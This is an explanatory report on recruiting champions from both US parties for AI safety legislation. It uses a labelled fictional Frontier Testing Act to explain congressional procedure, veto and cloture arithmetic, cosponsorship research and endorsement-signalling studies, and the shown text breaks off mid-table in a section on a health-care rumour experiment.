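# Winning champions in both parties for AI safety policy, and what makes them effective

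## What is a political champion, and why seek one in each party?

AI safety policy covers the laws and government programmes that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or a system acting against its operators' wishes. In the United States, most proposals for binding rules concern frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Neither party usually holds enough seats in Congress to pass a national law on these models by itself, so advocates look for champions among both Republicans and Democrats.

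In this report, a champion is a person with standing in a party who uses their time, reputation and bargaining power to get a measure adopted. The word has no official meaning in Congress, and journalists often use it for anyone who has signed on to a bill. Signing on takes much less effort than working to get a bill adopted, and that difference matters to an advocate deciding whom to approach.

The proposals vary in detail but draw on the same few demands: testing before release, outside audits, reports to the government when something goes wrong, and a power to halt a dangerous model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one such list from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders that wants mandatory incident reports, authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. The government already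 has a testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). Many documents still use the previous name, CAISI.

### One bill and the people around it

The Frontier Testing Act, a bill invented for this example, would require any company that trains a frontier model to submit it to CAISI before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce order the company to suspend a model that is causing harm.

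Representative Marlowe, a first-term Democrat who is also fictional, introduces the bill in the House, which makes him its sponsor. Sixty colleagues, nine of them Republicans, sign on as cosponsors. If Marlowe and a Republican had put the bill forward jointly, people would call them cross-party sponsors, although the House would still record one as the sponsor and the other as a cosponsor. Cosponsoring requires little effort or commitment. A member can cosponsor hundreds of bills in a two-year Congress, and doesn't have to attend a bill's hearing or even vote for it.

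Representative Brandt, a senior Democrat on the committee that will handle the bill, does more. She asks the chair for a hearing date and gives up the slot she wanted for her own bill to get it. In the other chamber, Senator Tennant, a Republican, visits fifteen colleagues one at a time, learns that several object to the 15-day deadline, and gets it extended to 30 days. When a donor complains, he defends the bill on conservative radio in his home state. Brandt and Tennant are champions, although neither introduced the bill and Brandt never cosponsored it. Sponsors are often champions of their own bills, and Marlowe may yet become one, but sponsoring the bill is not evidence that he is one.

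A retired admiral then tells a veterans' convention that the Act would protect the power grid. He is a validator, a trusted figure, often outside the legislature, whose endorsement signals to a group that a measure fits its values. If the audience knows he is a Republican, his support may also serve as a party cue, information about a measure's backers that people use as a shortcut in judging it. He can make it easier for Tennant's colleagues to support the Act, but he has no vote to trade and may have no further involvement with the bill after the speech.

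The term most easily confused with "champion" is "policy entrepreneur", which comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes policy entrepreneurs as people who invest time, energy, reputation or money in promoting a proposal because they expect some return, which may simply be seeing a policy they believe in adopted. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems come to officials' attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political climate shifts with elections and public mood. Occasionally a window opens in which the three can join, and the entrepreneur is ready to join them. For the Frontier Testing Act, this might be a lawyer at a research institute who has spent four years redrafting the testing clauses. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network and a new majority took office, she could bring Brandt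 a finished text within a week.

Kingdon's entrepreneurs can work anywhere, including Congress, an agency, an interest group or a university, so an elected champion may well be one. The lawyer, however, has no standing in either party and needs someone who has it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, advises people to draft excellent AI legislation now, because willingness to act after another shocking incident could be 10 or 100 times greater than today. His advice fits Kingdon's model closely, but a member of Congress would still have to sponsor the legislation.

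### Where the bill can die

The Speaker of the House refers Marlowe's bill to a committee of jurisdiction, the committee with authority to consider, amend and advance bills on its subject. Its chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and can kill it by doing nothing. Democrats will hold the chairs when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, but it is not yet settled which chairs will matter most on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker, declined as recently as October to rule out a special panel on AI, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. If a bill falls under two committees, either chair can stall it. Dealing with these chairs is Brandt's part of the work, and a Republican could do little of it for her.

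If the committee approves the bill, the House leadership decides when and how it reaches the floor. A contested bill usually needs a simple majority to pass, which is 218 votes if all 435 members take part. A bill with wide support can pass faster under suspension of the rules, which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires two thirds of those voting. The House needs the same share to override a veto, so a suspension vote is an early but imperfect sign of whether it might do so.

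The Senate has its own committees, and the majority party controls which measures get a floor vote, as CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* notes. On 1 December, the Democrats chose Chuck Schumer to remain their leader. Schumer can call up the bill, but a single objection can stop it from passing by unanimous consent. Opponents can then filibuster, keeping debate open until 60 senators vote to end it, which is called cloture. Senators can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so Tennant may have to hold his Republicans together for two cloture votes. The Senate then votes on the bill itself, which needs a simple majority to pass.

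Both chambers must pass identical text. If the Senate version has Tennant's 30-day deadline and the House version has Marlowe's 15-day deadline, the chambers have to agree on one and vote again. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or return it with a veto. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to pass it again.

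### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate, counting two independents who sit with the party, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. They have won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, as Commander reported in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (2026) after a recount in Minnesota. Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December, each between a Democrat and a Republican (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats will therefore finish with 260 to 262 House seats.

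| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| House override | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats don't need a Republican champion to pass an ordinary bill in the House, because they could lose 42 of their own members and still reach 218 votes. They do need Republicans in the Senate, where cloture takes one Republican in eleven and overriding a veto takes one in four. Overriding a veto in the House takes a larger number of Republicans than in the Senate, but a smaller share, about one in six.

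Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, and he names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who have pushed for action. He is much less hopeful about getting 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, unless there is another alarming incident or the bill is weakened so much that it does little. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This public support has not yet produced a supermajority in Congress, and a Republican champion is useful for narrowing that gap.

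The table assumes that every Democrat votes yes. If five Democratic senators decided that the power to suspend a model went too far, cloture would need nine Republican votes and an override would need sixteen. A Democratic champion is worth having even in a Congress that Democrats control, because a Republican vote has to replace each Democratic vote lost.

Absences also matter, but they affect cloture and override votes differently. Cloture takes three fifths of all sitting senators, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override takes two thirds of those voting, so absences can reduce the number of votes needed. In May 2020, 49 senators voted to override President Trump's veto of a resolution on war with Iran and 44 voted against. The override failed because, with 93 senators voting, it needed 62 votes. If six Republicans stayed away from an override vote on the Frontier Testing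 Act, seven others would be enough. Tennant could therefore ask a colleague who was too nervous to vote for the override to stay away instead.

### The president's position and preemption

The override figures matter because Trump has opposed binding rules on AI developers. He has said repeatedly that he wants the United States to beat China in AI and that regulation could slow the country down, as McQue reported in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). He has supported self-regulation instead, and in late September he signed an accord with AI companies that he described as morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, the companies have since committed to setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.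 The accord and the Frontier Testing Act both include audits, but under the Act a company that refused one would be breaking the law.

The administration has also opposed a Republican's bill. When Doug Fiefia, a state legislator in Utah, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". Having a champion from the president's own party did not save the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

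Cyprus Mail's *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him* (2026) reports that Trump pledged on 20 November to veto what Democrats in the new Congress send him, then said the threat could bring them to work with him. He named healthcare and immigration as common ground. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told McQue that Trump may still be open to persuasion on AI safety because he "changes his mind every day". If Sanders is right, a Republican with access to the White House could be worth more than several votes, since Congress would not need to override a veto if Trump signed the bill.

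Congress has rarely overridden Trump's vetoes. According to Lynn's *Trump Says "I'm Gonna Be Vetoing a Lot of Things"*, it overrode one of the ten in his first term. In December 2025 he vetoed two bills, one on a water conduit and one on land for a Native American tribe, and in January the same House that had passed them failed to override him. Legislators who vote for a bill may not vote for it again over a president's objection. Trump can use the veto to stop legislation that lacks support from both parties, according to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election*. He can also stop many bills that have such support, until a quarter of the Senate's Republicans are willing to defy him.

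The only successful override was of a veto of the annual defence authorisation bill, which points to another way to pass AI policy. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president finds hard to refuse, such as those that fund the government or the military. Champions would still matter, though the useful ones may sit on the committees that write those bills.

Trump does want preemption, which a statute could give him. A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same subject, under the Constitution's rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can make preemption broader or narrower. Suppose the Frontier Testing Act sets a 30-day deadline for incident reports, while one state requires them within 10 days and another allows 60. If the Act sets a ceiling, the first state can no longer enforce its 10-day rule. Under floor preemption,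 it can still enforce that rule, and only the 60-day rule is displaced. A broader clause could bar states from regulating incident reports at all, whether or not their rules conflict with the federal one.

The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, contends that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law in this way. A clause passed by Congress would have a much stronger legal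 basis. A Republican champion therefore has reason to bargain for one, while Democrats who value strict state laws have reason to be wary of such a deal.

### Two claims to test

One of the two claims behind seeking champions in both parties is that they help a measure pass. Given the Senate arithmetic, the Frontier Testing Act would need Republican votes, but Tennant might not be the reason it got them. Four Republicans might support the Act because their constituents are frightened of AI. Tennant might also have chosen it because it already looked likely to pass, in which case his support would reflect the bill's prospects without improving them. Evidence for the claim has to separate champions' effect on a bill's chances from their reasons for backing it.

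The other claim is that champions in both parties help a measure last, because Republicans who had bargained over the Act and defended it at home would be slower to dismantle it. A later Congress can repeal the Act or refuse to fund CAISSI, and a later president can enforce it half-heartedly. Trump's rollback of Biden administration AI policies fits the idea that one party's work is vulnerable when the other takes power. But it is weak evidence, because a president can undo much of his predecessor's executive policy on his own authority, whereas Congress must pass a new law to repeal a statute. The protection is also limited because champions retire and lose elections. Democrats took nine Republican-held Senate seats in November 2026 alone, and a law that relied on one of those senators for its Republican support would lose that support in the new Congress.

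## Do bills with support from both parties get further?

Most research on whether support from both parties helps a bill pass relies on cosponsors. Congress records who signs each bill and when, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the visits and favours that make someone a champion. The studies therefore measure a form of support that takes little effort, but *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) cites earlier research showing that members who cosponsor a bill rarely vote against it later.

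### Measuring success and support

Their study compares two numbers for each member of Congress. One is the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which measures how far a legislator's own bills advance, weighted by significance. Volden and Wiseman developed the score, which covers five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and becoming law. *The Bipartisan Path Revisited* (Dobson, 2025), which applies the method to state legislatures, gives the weights as 1 for a commemorative bill, such as one naming a post office, 5 for a substantive bill, and 10 for a substantive bill that is also significant.

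At each stage, researchers calculate the legislator's share of the chamber's weighted total. They add the five shares and multiply by a fifth of the number of legislators, which makes the average score 1. Suppose one member's bills in a chamber of 100 make up 1 per cent of the total at introduction and 2 per cent at the committee stage, then go no further. The shares add up to 0.03, and multiplying by 20 gives a score of 0.6. Because few bills reach the later stages, a bill that becomes law usually makes up a much larger share of the total at those stages than at introduction.

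The other number is the average share of cosponsors from the other party on a legislator's bills, leaving out bills with no cosponsors. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, sponsored five House bills in 2013–14, two of which drew cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one bill and two of the three on the other, so Aderholt's average was 0.533. Between 1973 and 2016, House members averaged 0.29 and senators 0.35.

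Nine of the 60 cosponsors of Marlowe's Frontier Testing Act, or 15 percent, are Republicans. He would reach the House average if 12 more Republicans and no more Democrats signed on.

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues use the share of cosponsors who come from the other party, rather than the number, because bills collect cosponsors as they advance. The number would rise with a bill's success even if those cosponsors had contributed nothing to it. But the share can also mislead, because Marlowe could raise his by persuading Democrats to withdraw their names, which would be unlikely to help the Act.

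### What happened in Congress

The researchers tested two opposing predictions about support from the other party. One was that it helps a bill, because committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that look likely to pass, and because negotiation tends to remove whatever the other side finds hardest to accept. The other was that it hurts, because majority-party leaders influence which bills the chairs take up, and they see enthusiasm within their own party as a sign that a bill fits their agenda. Dennis Hastert, a former Republican Speaker, would only move bills that most of his own party supported.

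The records of every representative and senator from 1973 to 2016 support the first prediction. After the researchers controlled for seniority, ideology, committee posts, election results and the average number of cosponsors, a member whose cosponsors all came from the other party had a predicted score 0.433 points higher in the House, and 0.330 points higher in the Senate, than one whose cosponsors all came from their own party. Hardly any member changes that much, so a more realistic comparison is an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely members differ. That is about 19 percentage points in both chambers, and it is associated with a gain of 0.08 points in the House and 0.06 in the Senate, or 8 and 6 per cent of the average score.

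This gain is modest. In the House, it is about the same as the gain that goes with one and a half extra terms of seniority, whereas chairing a committee goes with a gain of 2.77 points, about 33 times as much. The same increase in the other party's share goes with 0.09 more laws per two-year Congress, so a representative would have to sustain it for about 21 years to expect one extra law. Because few bills become law in any Congress, even a useful improvement in a member's odds produces few extra laws.

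Moderates might find it easier both to attract cosponsors from the other party and to pass bills, in which case the cosponsors would not be the reason the bills passed. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues therefore compared each legislator with the same legislator in other Congresses, a method known as fixed effects. For example, if Senator Tennant drew 20 per cent of his cosponsors from the Democrats in one Congress and 40 per cent in the next, they would check whether his score rose as well. Traits that stay the same throughout his career can't explain such a change. When the researchers also compared different legislators with each other, the House coefficient was 0.552. Roughly four fifths of that association remained when they compared legislators only with themselves.

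The study also found no reliable sign that the benefit had faded as the parties moved apart, or that it depended on the size of the majority. The second result is relevant to the next House, where Democrats will be at least 42 seats above a bare majority. That margin is not unusual, since the average in the study was about 35 seats. Members of the minority party benefited by about the same proportion as members of the majority.

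### A weaker result in the states

Dobson extended the analysis to 401,720 bills introduced in 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018. Dobson had to exclude Nebraska because its legislature is nonpartisan, and Kansas and Idaho because committees introduce most of their bills. The coefficient on the other party's share was 0.164, compared with 0.272 for chairing a committee.

Dobson describes the effect of having cosponsors from the other party as about two thirds the size of the effect of chairing a committee. That comparison is generous because it assumes that the share of a legislator's cosponsors who come from the other party rises from zero to 100 percent. In the states, a standard deviation in that share is 20 percentage points, and an increase of that size goes with a gain of only 0.033 points, about an eighth of the gain from chairing a committee.

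The state result also depends more on the choice of model. Without control variables, the coefficient was 0.081, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Dobson also found modest evidence that support from the other party helps a bill less in chambers where the majority is extremely secure.

### When more support stops helping

A sponsor who wins over the other party but loses their own is unlikely to get far. To allow for this, both studies also fitted a curve, adding the square of the share to the model. For the states, where *s* is the other party's share of cosponsors, the predicted contribution to a legislator's score is:

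1.118*s* − 1.237*s*²

The slope of this curve, 1.118 − 2.474*s*, reaches zero when *s* is 0.452, so the predicted score peaks when about 45 per cent of cosponsors come from the other party. In Congress the peak is close to 50 per cent in both chambers. The table uses the two studies' coefficients to compare legislators with one who has no cosponsors from the other party.

| Share from the other party | Predicted gain, US House | Predicted gain, state legislatures |
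|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 100% | −0.02 | −0.12 |

Each ten-point increase in the share adds less to the predicted score than the one before. In the states, the first ten points add 0.10, while going from 30 to 40 per cent adds about 0.025. Past the peak, a higher share lowers the score.

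If the Frontier Testing Act were Marlowe's only bill with cosponsors, 12 more Republican cosponsors would raise his predicted score by about 0.14, and another 12 would add only 0.06. An advocate with time to recruit a few more Republicans would do better to recruit them for a bill that has hardly any than for one that already has plenty.

However, the peak is not a target. A quadratic curve is always symmetrical, so the steep fall at high shares may partly reflect the formula, especially since most legislators are well below the peak. Dobson's separate estimate for members of state majority parties peaks at a lower share, about 38 per cent.

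### Returning the favour

Legislators who cosponsor more of the other party's bills also attract more of its members to their own, a pattern Harbridge-Yong and colleagues call reciprocity. When the share of a representative's cosponsorships that go to the other party's bills is ten percentage points higher, the other party's share of cosponsors on the representative's own bills is about three points higher. The difference is five and a half points in the Senate and, by Dobson's estimate, a little over two in the states. The pattern extends beyond moderates. Some representatives far from the centre who give a quarter of their cosponsorships to the other party attract more of its members than centrists who give it none.

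Signing the other party's bills didn't directly raise a legislator's effectiveness. Any benefit has to come through the cosponsors it attracts to the legislator's own bills. Representatives who give ten percentage points more of their cosponsorships to the other party's bills get three points more of their own cosponsors from that party, which adds only about 0.014 to their predicted effectiveness score. Tennant may have good reasons to sign Democrats' bills, but doing so probably won't rescue the Act.

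The researchers measured the support each member gave and received over the same two years, so the figures also don't show who repaid whom. A representative who switched from tax to veterans' health care, where the parties often agree, might sign more of the other party's bills and attract more signatures from its members without anyone returning a favour.

### How often one party gets its way alone

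A majority party in Congress rarely gets most of what it wants over the other party's opposition. Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, identified 254 priorities of the majority parties between 1985 and 2016, mainly from leaders' opening speeches and the bills whose numbers were reserved for those leaders. The majority got nothing it wanted on 124 of these, or 49 per cent. On ten, or 4 per cent, it got most of what it wanted even though most of the other party voted against it in both chambers and none of that party's top leaders endorsed the result. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was one of the ten.

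Nine of those victories came when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The tenth was a set of budget rules that didn't need the president's signature. Democrats in the next Congress will face a Republican president, so they will largely be unable to win on AI this way.

The 4 per cent figure uses a strict definition of victory. If partial successes count as well, the majority enacted 28 of its 129 successful priorities, or 22 per cent, against most of the other party in both chambers. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026) extended the list to 312 priorities up to 2024, of which 152 led to a new law. In 14 per cent of these successes, the majority pushed through a proposal that the minority strongly opposed, without making significant concessions. The biggest recent exception to the pattern of bipartisan lawmaking is the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which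 extended Trump's earlier tax cuts. Curry and Lee call it the most ambitious law that a single party has enacted.

The most common path, at 54 per cent, was to start with a partisan proposal and then back down on its most contentious parts. In 33 per cent of cases the majority sought broad support from the outset, and in 8 per cent it traded some of its priorities for some of the minority's. Some laws took more than one path. A bill therefore doesn't have to start with sponsors from both parties. Brandt and her fellow Democrats could introduce a strong bill alone and bring in Republicans later, though they would probably have to give something up.

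Most of the successful priorities in these figures had support from both parties, but this doesn't mean that most priorities with such support succeed. To estimate how much the support improves a bill's chances, one would also need to know how many failed bills had it. A bill's likely success can also produce the support, because, as Curry and Lee note, members of the minority may vote for a bill once its passage looks inevitable so that they can claim some of the credit.

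### Did the support cause the success?

The same problem affects cosponsorship, especially if members of the other party wait longer than the sponsor's allies to see whether a bill is likely to pass. Counting shares reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024* (Dobson and Lollis, 2026) provides a measure that could support a stricter test. It covers 147,669 bills and counts only cosponsors who signed on the day of introduction. Those cosponsors can't have been responding to a committee's approval, though they may still have signed because they expected the bill to succeed.

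Uncontroversial bills could also explain the link between bipartisan cosponsorship and passage, since they attract cosponsors from both parties and tend to pass. But Harbridge-Yong and colleagues find that leaving commemorative bills out of the cosponsorship measure barely changes the House coefficient, from 0.433 to 0.430. They also find that a higher share of cosponsors from the other party is associated with more progress at every House stage from committee action onwards, but not with introducing more bills. The pattern holds even for major laws that attract media attention.

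These checks rule out the crudest version of the objection, but they don't account for the many substantive bills that provoke little opposition, such as one asking CAISI to write a report on testing methods. Comparing legislators with themselves doesn't solve this, because a representative could sponsor several of these bills in one Congress and more contentious ones in the next. Their share and their score could then fall together even if the cosponsors had made no difference.

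The effectiveness score also omits some important ways of making law. It gives no credit for amendments, which Harbridge-Yong and colleagues leave to future research, or for text that Congress copies from one member's bill into another's. The second omission matters for AI because attaching provisions to a defence bill may be one of the better ways past a veto. The researchers addressed this omission with another test, which credited House members when substantial parts of their bills appeared in laws sponsored by others. Effectiveness was still associated with support from the other party, although the data excluded the appropriations bills that fund the government.

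More seriously for AI safety, the score doesn't measure how strict a law is. If Congress stripped the Frontier Testing Act of the power to suspend dangerous models and made its compulsory audits voluntary, Marlowe would get just as much credit, provided the law still counted as significant. Media attention is a reasonable sign that a law matters to people, but a poor guide to whether it would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The studies can't show whether support from both parties helps strong bills pass or mostly helps weak ones.

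A sponsor's effort could also explain part of the association. In Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions*, Harbridge-Yong points out that some legislators don't value passing laws, particularly conservatives who want to limit government and may benefit when Congress does nothing. A senator who does want to pass a law may recruit cosponsors from the other party, but he may also lobby the committee chair, settle disputes over the text and keep asking for a vote. Some of the bill's progress would then be due to this other work rather than to the cosponsors.

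That possibility is encouraging for anyone seeking champions, because it suggests that a champion's work may matter more than the number of signatures. But the score can't test it, because it credits only a bill's sponsor. Tennant would get no credit for persuading his colleagues to support the Frontier Testing Act, and Brandt's score might fall because she gave up her own bill's hearing so that Marlowe's bill could have one.

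## Does an endorsement from an unexpected side change minds?

Most senators and nearly all voters will never read the Frontier Testing Act, so they will judge it partly by who supports it. Senator Tennant's support could influence them more than another Democrat's, because few people expect a Republican who dislikes regulation to favour new rules for AI companies. They might take his support as evidence that the Act is good. Other Republicans might also take it as reassurance that a conservative can back the Act. These two effects are easy to confuse, but they depend on different traits of the endorser.

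### Why surprising support carries information

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice, and concluded that the best adviser need not be neutral. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this model to foreign policy. Myers argues that when an adviser who usually favours a course of action warns against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. The same reasoning applies when a habitual opponent supports something.

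Suppose a voter thinks the Act is as likely to be sound as unsound, a prior probability of 0.5. Representative Brandt likes technology bills, and endorses 95 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the Act is sound once the voter hears that she has endorsed it:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The voter has learned very little, because Brandt would probably have endorsed the Act either way. Tennant endorses only 40 per cent of sound bills and 5 per cent of unsound ones. If he endorses the Act, the probability becomes:

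(0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

Tennant's endorsement is stronger evidence that the Act is sound because he is eight times as likely to endorse a sound bill as an unsound one, while Brandt is only about 1.2 times as likely. Surprise alone isn't enough, because a senator who endorsed 4 per cent of bills at random would surprise people by endorsing the Act but give the voter no reason to move from 0.5.

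The voter can also learn from a refusal. The probability would fall to 0.39 if Tennant declined to endorse the Act, and to 0.20 if Brandt declined. An advocate who concentrates on winning over Republicans therefore can't take the usual supporters for granted, even though their endorsements seem to add little. If Tennant and Brandt both endorsed the Act after judging it independently, the probability would be 0.90, barely higher than with Tennant alone.

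This assumes that the voter believes Tennant judged the bill on its merits. If the voter thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he traded his endorsement for a favour and would have endorsed any bill, the probability after he endorses the Act is 0.66 instead of 0.89. Champions have to bargain, but their endorsements can become less convincing when voters see them do it. The voter also has to know Tennant's record as a sceptic, because otherwise his endorsement is no more persuasive than any other politician's.

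*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) applies similar reasoning to elections. The title refers to President Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who visited communist China in 1972. In the model, the government knows more than voters about the state of the world, and voters are unsure of the government's ideology. If a dove proposes peace, voters can't tell whether conditions favour peace or the dove just wants it. They have less reason to suspect a hawk of wanting peace for its own sake. Under some conditions, a governing party's electoral prospects improve when it proposes a policy less typical of the party. Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that a policy's credibility depends on the combination of policy and politician, so Tennant might be persuasive about regulating AI but unpersuasive about cutting taxes.

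*Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes disputes over information, which people could resolve if they had it, from disputes over values, on which agreement is impossible. This limits how much an unexpected endorsement can do. Whether testing before release would catch a dangerous capability is mostly a question of information, so Tennant's endorsement could help to settle it. But whether the government should have the power to suspend a company's product is largely a question of values, and a Republican who understands the suspension clause and objects to it on principle has little to learn from Tennant's judgement of its quality.

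### Vouching for a group's values

Such a Republican might still listen to someone who shares those principles. According to a review in Reason, the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles describe a process they call identity vouching in their book *Prison Break*. People become willing to consider an unorthodox idea when a leader or organisation they trust supports it. The endorser shows that the idea fits the group's values, usually by arguing for it in the group's own terms.

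Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, trace the conservative turn against mass imprisonment largely to Charles Colson, an aide to Nixon who spent seven months in federal prison after the Watergate scandal. He became an evangelical Christian and founded Prison Fellowship, a ministry for prisoners, in 1976. Many conservatives thought his views on prisons were eccentric, but they couldn't dismiss him as a liberal because he agreed with them on abortion and gay rights. Colson told evangelicals that a real belief in redemption had to include criminals.

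Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had served 25 months in prison, did much of the recruiting. He approached conservatives he had known for decades and asked for small favours, such as a phone call or a written endorsement, which often led to larger ones. An early ally was Grover Norquist, an anti-tax campaigner who in 1993 had urged conservatives to make crime an election theme. Norquist changed his mind partly because people he respected kept bringing him the ideas, including David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," Norquist said. Newt Gingrich, who had championed tough sentencing as a congressman, later credited Colson and Nolan with changing his views.

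Colson would have been much less useful if he had broken with conservatives on several issues at once. A Republican who often votes with Democrats may be easy to recruit for an AI bill, but other Republicans have less reason to trust that person's judgement of what a conservative can support. Such a person is also a weak sceptic under the signalling argument. Dagan and Teles put ideological credibility first among the qualities such a leader needs. They add that none of the main conservative reformers was an expert on sentencing policy, though all took the time to understand it. The retired admiral who speaks for the Frontier Testing Act could therefore be effective without knowing much about machine learning, provided his audience trusts him on security.

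An endorsement that reassures one group may do nothing for another. The Marshall Project's *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015) reports that some progressives suspected the conservative reformers of wanting to cut taxes and hand prisons to private companies. Liberal foundations got around this by caring more about the outcome than the reasons for it. They funded conservative groups, let them choose their own arguments, and didn't insist on credit.

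The reformers eventually won federal laws. In 2008, President George W. Bush signed the Second Chance Act, which funds help for released prisoners. A decade later, President Trump signed the First Step Act, which the White House had endorsed. It shortened some mandatory minimum sentences, and Reason describes it as the first major criminal justice reform in years.

Dagan and Teles doubt that others can easily repeat this success. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, and after the attacks of September 2001 voters worried more about terrorism, so Republicans could support cutting prison numbers without giving up a winning issue. No powerful group in the Republican coalition opposed this. It also meant cutting a government programme, which suited conservatives who already distrusted the state. Dagan and Teles think a similar coalition is unlikely on issues that involve more regulation,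 taxation or spending.

That is a serious warning for AI safety, because the Frontier Testing Act would create new regulation and a Republican president opposes binding rules. But the comparison isn't entirely discouraging, because a Republican who supports AI safety rules today is mostly agreeing with Republican voters, while one who was lenient on crime in 1990 was defying them.

### What experiments on voters have found

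The prison case can't show how much difference the endorsements made, because nobody knows what would have happened without Colson. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by showing people the same policy and changing only the supporters named.

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave students a fabricated news report on a welfare proposal. The proposal was either more generous than any existing programme, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month, or harsher than any, paying $250. Cohen told half the students that 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans supported the proposal, and reversed the percentages for the rest. The students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

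| Supporters and policy | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats, stringent | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans, generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans, stringent | 2.55 | 4.86 |

The students mostly followed their party, whatever the policy, but they rated the proposal's details as a much stronger influence on their views than their party's position. The closest parallel to Tennant is the case in which the Republican Party backed generous welfare. Conservatives gave that proposal 6.13, the highest rating in the study, compared with 2.38 when Democrats backed the same text. Liberals rated it 1.47 points lower when Republicans backed it, so Republican backing gained far more support among conservatives than it lost among liberals.

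Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that students liked a policy more when it ran against its supporters' reputation, regardless of the students' own politics. When Republicans were the supporters, the average rating was 4.94 for generous welfare and 3.70 for stringent welfare. When Democrats were the supporters, it was 4.59 for stringent welfare and 3.88 for generous, but this difference was too uncertain to rely on. The overall pattern fits the signalling argument, but Cohen noted that students might have preferred moderates or paid more attention to a message they didn't expect.

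Cohen analysed the answers of only 72 students, selected for their strong political views. A more important limit is that he tested the backing of almost an entire party. Tennant is one senator, and President Trump, a fellow Republican, disagrees with him. Republican voters would hear from both men, and Cohen's results might predict that they would follow Trump.

In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky tested the effect of an endorsement from a single politician. In May 2010 he surveyed 1,701 American adults about a false rumour that the new health care law required elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. A control group read nothing, and other groups read a news story containing the rumour, either alone or with a correction. In one version Senator John Isakson, a Republican, also rejected the rumour, and in another Representative Earl Blumenauer, a Democrat,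 did so. Both had helped draft the relevant provision. Berinsky reported separate results for attentive respondents, who had passed two checks on whether they were reading the questions.

| What people read | Rejected the rumour, everyone | Rejected the rumour, attentive | Supported the law, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 42% |
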